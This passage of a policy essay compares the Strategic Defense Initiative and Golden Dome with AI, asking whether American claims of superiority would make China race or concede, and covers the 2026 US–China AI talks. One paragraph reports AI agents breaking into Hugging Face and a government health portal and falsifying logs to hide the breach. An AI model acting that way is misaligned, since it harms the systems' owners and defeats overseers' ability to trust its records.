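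Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that Chinese leaders have not yet recognised the importance of AGI but will. If he is right, their present policies are a poor guide to what they will do in a few years. This is possible, and the Soviet Union also took more than two years to approve its large programmes. But a prediction that China will race later is not evidence that it is racing now, and American declarations could help make the prediction come true.

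Chinese companies can compete for the frontier without a state AGI programme. Their models remain only months behind the leading American ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position could join a race quite quickly by giving its best companies more money and chips.

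The military evidence is even stronger. Two American officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China was developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input, and some researchers think China spends about as much on autonomous weapons as America does. The officials have a stake in the subject, but China has also displayed real drones in a parade. Although China is competing hard in weapons and chips, there is little public evidence that the state is racing to build AGI. Americans who cite that competition to justify an AGI project are responding to something China has not been shown to be doing.

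### The US–China dialogue of 2026

When they met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also led the trade talks, ran the AI session.

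Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House called these talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, China can't learn anything about American capabilities from the name.

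The White House's document did not explain which officials would run the incident channel or what they would have to report, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to tell the other side about.

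There is no public confirmation that the November round of US-China AI talks took place. Bessent described its purposes in a speech on 10 November, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as hoping to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the talks as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result by the start of December. The officials may have met without announcing it, or the talks may have been postponed.

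Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In 2024, Xi and Biden agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is broader, but neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

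American strength is one possible explanation for the talks. Niall Ferguson argued that China needed to negotiate because it was behind, and the timing fits, since Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, in April, and Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May. But Washington wanted something from the talks too. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials also thought talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's progress and weaknesses. And Beijing had taken part in the Geneva talks two years earlier, before Mythos existed.

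The AI accidents of that summer probably influenced what the two sides discussed. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Before the September summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed agents that escape control and cyberattacks by groups that no state directs. The incident channel makes most sense as a response to such events. But the accidents cannot explain the decision to hold talks, because the leaders had made that decision in May. They also did not make American dominance look more appealing, since the agents came from an American company.

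Trade bargaining best explains when and where the officials met. The September agreement was part of a package that included reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Adding AI to the negotiation was also convenient because the same two officials were already meeting. This does not show that either country cut tariffs in exchange for the AI talks.

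By November, China's most pressing concern was new American chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero saying China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". If American power brought Beijing into talks, it was probably through these controls rather than claims of superiority. Trump declared in Shenzhen that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". The same week, the Chinese embassy in Washington called for more communication and for AI that stays under human control, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

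So far China has made no visible concession on AI. It has agreed to talk and to share warnings, as has the United States. Beijing does not seem to have made the talks depend on an end to the chip controls. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, had recommended in May that the two governments discuss chips separately to improve the atmosphere. Moscow, by contrast, insisted on tying an agreement on missiles to SDI, which delayed the agreement until 1987.

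## How far a lesson from missile defence carries over to AI

The Soviet Union could rely on countermeasures to SDI because a missile shield had a single purpose, was years away and was subject to physical limits that Soviet engineers could work with. AI differs on all three points. It also differs because private companies build it, China is a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was, and the builder could lose control of what it makes. Most of these differences give a rival more reason to race than to rely on cheap countermeasures, and few make it more likely to concede.

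| Feature | SDI in the 1980s | AI today | Response the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One military task | Many civilian and military uses | Racing |
| Builder | A government programme | Companies that sell and publish | Racing, mostly by following closely |
| Limits | Engineers could estimate them | Nobody knows them | Racing as insurance, or an early attack |
| State of the technology | Unbuilt | Works in part | Racing, or concession if the gap is very large |
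| Rival's economy | Stagnant | Large and industrially strong | Racing |
| Worst accident | The shield lets missiles through | The builder loses control | Shared limits, or sabotage |

### One job against many

A Soviet missile shield would have earned the Soviet economy nothing, whereas a Chinese AI model can help run a factory or a hospital. China would therefore have good reason to pay for much of its AI even if no American official had ever mentioned dominance. In the earlier decision model, this makes racing less costly for the rival, because the programme's economic returns cover part of its cost.

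AI's generality also makes it harder to say when anyone has won. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the host remarks that nobody really won the electricity race. Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, agrees that the idea of a race misleads policymakers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold that gives a country a decisive advantage. If they are right, there may never be a moment when the rival has to concede. Aschenbrenner expects such a moment because he thinks AI will soon improve itself very quickly, and present evidence can't rule that out.

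Limits on AI would also be harder to negotiate. At Reykjavik the two sides argued about whether the United States could test SDI outside the laboratory, but both could at least understand the limit in dispute. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can serve a bank and an army, so an inspector checking what a country was doing would have to look into its commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks.

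In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible, because governments can hide or falsify software and training data. Large data centres are much harder to hide, so a limit on computing power might still work where a limit on software would not. But China has less reason to offer concessions in return for an American promise that it cannot check.

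### Companies that sell and publish

SDI belonged to the American government, so Reagan could have accepted limits on it. An American president who promised to slow down AI would have to restrain several competing companies, which might be possible. Graylin says that, within days of a supposedly voluntary executive order on AI in 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline. If his account is right, Washington can act quickly against one company, though this is easier than holding back a whole industry for years.

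Private development also lets a rival country follow without its government deciding to race. By Graylin's account, DeepSeek was a laboratory of about 100 people that the Chinese government barely noticed until its models became famous. Developers can also download and improve open AI models, which Soviet engineers could not do with SDI technology. The Cipher Brief reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants.

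This encourages racing, but often it is ordinary commercial competition that no declaration started. It also makes the effect of declarations harder to detect. When a Chinese company releases a better model, it may be responding to a speech in Washington, but it is more likely responding to a domestic competitor.

### Limits that engineers could calculate

Soviet experts disagreed about when SDI might arrive, but they knew a good deal about how to beat it. The important timings are still public. In War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, critics of missile defence estimate that interceptors in orbit cannot confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after a missile takes off. For most current long-range missiles, that leaves 45 to 75 seconds to hit the missile before it releases its warheads. For a submarine-launched missile that burns for only 100 seconds,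 it leaves 25 seconds. An engineer who wants to defeat the defence therefore knows to aim for a missile that releases its warheads in under 75 seconds, before the interceptors can confidently fire.

Nobody can do this calculation for AI. Graylin's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing power might halve a model's error rate, while a change to the algorithm could bring a five- or tenfold gain. If that is roughly right, Chinese analysts could count every American data centre and still badly misjudge what the next model will do.

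Kreps and her colleagues disagree about how dangerous this uncertainty is. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies under pressure already cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller makes the point most relevant to declarations, which is that a government may attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if the belief is false.

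Soviet leaders were uncertain about SDI, but their engineers were fairly sure that their countermeasures would work whenever the shield was deployed. A government facing a rival's pursuit of superintelligence has no such assurance, so it has more reason to build its own system as insurance or, if it thinks it is too late for that, to attack.

### What working AI proves to a rival

In 1983 the Soviet Union had almost nothing to inspect when the Strategic Defense Initiative was announced, whereas China can look at AI systems that already have serious capabilities, particularly in hacking. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Chinese officials can conclude that AI can break into real computer systems without having to believe American speeches.

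It takes several more steps to conclude that the United States will soon have a decisive advantage. One reason for doubt, according to Graylin, is that even a vastly intelligent machine needs data, tools and experiments to learn anything new about the world, and experiments take time. The Cipher Brief adds that armed forces need tested systems that fit their tasks, and that the American military can take over a year to approve a vendor and its model. A laboratory can therefore have the best model for months before any soldier uses it.

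A demonstration can also encourage a rival by showing how close it already is. The Cipher Brief puts China two to three months behind the United States, compared with an earlier assumption of more than a year. Graylin says Chinese models come within 2 or 3 per cent of American ones on standard tests, although China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year and the United States over $1 trillion. His comparison probably overstates how close the Chinese models are, because small gaps on tests can hide larger ones on difficult work, but a government that believes the comparison will want to keep competing.

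Chinese companies also provide demonstrations. In the same interview, Graylin describes a very large model that a food delivery company trained entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips, and he thinks it came within a few months of the leading American models. If he is right, both governments can see from the model that controlling the best chips gives the United States less leverage than it seemed to.

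Working AI could still lead a rival to make a concession if it revealed a gap that the rival could neither close nor work around. SDI never demonstrated such a gap, so the Soviet record doesn't test this possibility.

### A stronger rival

The theory that SDI exhausted the Soviet Union applies only to a rival that cannot afford to compete. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to The Cipher Brief, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. It also leads in 66 of the 74 technologies tracked by an Australian research institute, though that ranking counts influential research papers, not finished products.

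Charles Ferguson sees a similar imbalance in drones. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 million to 15 million of them in 2026, while the Pentagon aims for 300,000 by 2027. The comparison is a little unfair because the Chinese figure includes civilian drones, but the factories that make those can also make military ones. One Chinese weakness, he says, is that the country has little battlefield data for training military AI because it has not fought a war since 1979.

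Ferguson and The Cipher Brief both want Washington to change course, so they have reason to emphasise Chinese strength. China is short of chips and capital, but those shortages affect particular industries, whereas the Soviet Union's problems affected its whole economy.

### Losing control of the weapon

If SDI had failed in a war, missiles would have got through, whereas an advanced AI that escaped its developers' control could harm both its own country and its rivals. Giving way to the leader would not protect a rival from this danger, which makes concession less attractive. The danger could also lead the rival to sabotage a project it would otherwise have tolerated.

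The danger of losing control of AI gives the leading country a selfish reason to accept limits. Reagan thought that confining SDI to the laboratory would deprive Americans of future protection. A president who feared losing control of AI would gain some safety from a limit even if China offered nothing else in return. An agreement on AI could therefore be easier to reach than the one that failed at Reykjavik, provided that each side had some way to check compliance.

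### Golden Dome as a check on the rival

A new American missile shield makes it possible to compare China's response to missile defence with the Soviet Union's. On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to design what he now calls Golden Dome, a defence against missiles of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones. If Beijing responds to it much as Moscow responded to SDI, but responds differently to AI, the difference probably has more to do with AI than with China.

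Golden Dome resembles SDI. Its most contentious part is a fleet of orbiting interceptors, which Lair, Lewis and Stein (*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026) call more or less the same idea as Brilliant Pebbles, a late SDI design. They estimate that the fleet would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and that the United States would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. Cheap launches have removed one old obstacle, but Lair and colleagues still think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

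Golden Dome's aim has already shrunk, as SDI's did. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage should deter only an attack on America's leaders or a limited strike by a smaller nation. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything Trump ordered. Guetlein has said that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work for long, which is close to the cost test Paul Nitze set for SDI.

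China and Russia have objected to Golden Dome much as Soviet leaders objected to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Their joint statement of May 2025, quoted in CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, accused the United States of wanting to strike first and then "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability* that they repeated the charge a year later, days after Trump and Xi had met to improve relations.

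Chinese commentators are both worried and sceptical, as Soviet experts were. Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative*, describes an article on a state-run website about whether the shield was a real threat or a "paper tiger". The article cited an estimate by American physicists that stopping just ten solid-fuelled missiles would take 16,000 interceptors, and a former American official's view that 273 interceptors could stop 96 per cent of an attack. It concluded that Golden Dome would be dangerous either way, because even a useless shield would reveal how reckless Washington was. A rival who reasons like this will respond to a declaration without first deciding whether to believe it.

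Moscow has also returned to something like linkage. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. The offer depended on the United States not upsetting the balance. He specifically mentioned preparations to put interceptors in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told the state news agency TASS that the answer to Golden Dome need not be "a mirror response".

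In May 2026 Russia successfully tested Sarmat, a heavy missile with a fast-burning motor. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that the first regiment should be ready by the end of the year. War on the Rocks describes another Russian missile, Yars-M, that can carry its warheads on separate final stages. In 1987, Soviet designers similarly planned to give each missile several second stages. According to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), spending on Golden Dome also gives Russian planners more reason to prepare attacks on satellites in low orbit.

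Few of these weapons are responses to Golden Dome. Putin presented Sarmat and several others in 2018, and China was already expanding its nuclear forces and developing weapons that could approach from unexpected directions before Trump gave his order. CSIS expects both countries mainly to speed up existing programmes, and thinks China will probably treat Golden Dome as proof that its build-up was right. Soviet ministries did much the same when they put old projects into the plans of 1985 and 1987.

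The nearest thing to a Chinese copy of Golden Dome is a prototype that combines data from sensors in space, in the air, at sea and on the ground. Its developers say it can track a thousand missiles at once, according to The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), but tracking missiles is much easier than stopping them. Asia Times presents the project as a quick response to Trump's announcement of May 2025, but dates the first paper about the prototype to July. Engineers could hardly have designed such a system in two months, so the work almost certainly began before the announcement.

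China has sometimes responded to missile defence without building anything. When the United States deployed a THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea in 2017, China put prolonged economic pressure on South Korea, although Washington said the battery was there to stop North Korean missiles. The Soviet Union traded too little with American allies to do the same. China could put similar pressure on countries that host American data centres or join American AI programmes.

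Neither China nor Russia has publicly conceded anything to stop Golden Dome. They say that on 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on a declaration that nuclear war should never be fought. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) also reports pledges on the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but none on missile defence.

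China's response so far looks quite like the Soviet one, except that China has no known programme to match the shield. That difference may not last, because the Soviet government approved its large programmes almost 28 months after Reagan's speech, and Trump gave his order less than two years ago. China could also have made a similar decision already without outsiders knowing. The Soviet approval was secret, and historians know the details largely because Kataev kept his papers.

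There are also reasons not to count Golden Dome as a second, independent test. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* argues that Beijing and Moscow would object to any strong American defence, so their complaints reveal little about this one. Some of the people responding also remember SDI. Andrei Kokoshin, who helped lead the Soviet study of space weapons in 1983, doubts that the United States can keep paying for Golden Dome. Russia may seem to be repeating the Soviet pattern partly because its experts learned from the Soviet experience.

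### How far one case can move a belief

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much a case like SDI should change someone's mind. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that declaring superiority brings concessions. She reads the SDI record as favourable to this claim, and thinks the outcome was 80 per cent likely if the claim is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching likelihood gives 0.20 for true (0.25 × 0.8) and 0.15 for false (0.75 × 0.2). Since 0.20 is 57 per cent of the total, her belief in the claim should rise to 57 per cent.

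A colleague with the same starting belief gives weight to the fact that Moscow made its binding concessions after Gorbachev had begun to doubt the danger. He gives the outcome a probability of 0.3 if declarations bring concessions and 0.6 if they do not. His confidence that they do should fall to 14 per cent, which is 43 percentage points below the first official's, although both looked at the same events.

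Both have assumed that SDI is relevant to AI. Now suppose each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is irrelevant. If it is, the outcome had a probability of 0.5 whether or not declarations of AI superiority work. Her likelihoods therefore move halfway towards 0.5, to 0.65 and 0.35, and his move to 0.4 and 0.55.

| Reading of the SDI record | Belief if SDI is certainly relevant | Belief if there is an even chance it is irrelevant |
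|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 57% | 38% |
| Hostile | 14% | 20% |
| Undecided between the two | 31% | 28% |

The last row averages the two sets of likelihoods. Someone who finds both readings equally plausible, and sees an even chance that SDI doesn't apply to AI at all, should move from 25 to 28 per cent. An even chance may overstate SDI's relevance, given how many features differ between the two cases.

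Three independent cases, each as favourable as her discounted reading of SDI, would raise her belief from 25 to about 68 per cent. But people choose cases already knowing the outcomes, and an official who collects only memorable successes will become confident for bad reasons. SDI became famous partly because the Soviet Union collapsed, while hardly anyone cites Japan's Fifth Generation project as a lesson in how to make rivals give way.

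### Choosing and testing an analogy

Scholars who study how governments use history have found similar mistakes. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. He found that officials used historical comparisons to decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and whether force would work, not only to justify choices they had already made. They tended to pick cases that looked similar on the surface, and kept using them after colleagues had pointed out important differences.

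Many American policymakers compared Vietnam to Korea, where the United States had stopped an invasion from the north. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had no stable government and no clear front line. His objections were good, but policymakers kept making the comparison.

SDI made the Soviet Union fear losing its ability to retaliate, and only the most ambitious AI projects would give a rival the same fear. American presidents also made grand claims about both SDI and AI, but that similarity is superficial.

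The Cipher Brief warns that treating AI as a race risks "refighting the Cold War", but then recommends Cold War arms control as the precedent to follow. That analogy needs as much scrutiny as the race analogy, because AI is much harder to inspect than missiles.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials how to compare present problems with past ones, and described their methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They recommend separating what is known about the present from what is unclear and what people presume, then listing how the present case resembles the past one and how it differs. With AI, for example, China's industrial strength is known, the limits of the technology are unclear, and the idea that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent is a presumption.

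They also recommend asking what new evidence would change a plan. Russell Alexander, a public health expert, asked this in 1976, when American officials were planning to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, partly because the virus reminded them of the 1918 pandemic. The officials never gave him a proper answer, and the government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that did not come.

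Officials who expect China to give way could answer Alexander's question in advance. They might agree to abandon that expectation if China started a large state project to build superintelligence soon after an American declaration, and Washington had not tightened its chip controls in that period. Those who expect a race could agree to reconsider if China offered a real limit on its AI soon after such a declaration, without getting chips or lower tariffs in return.
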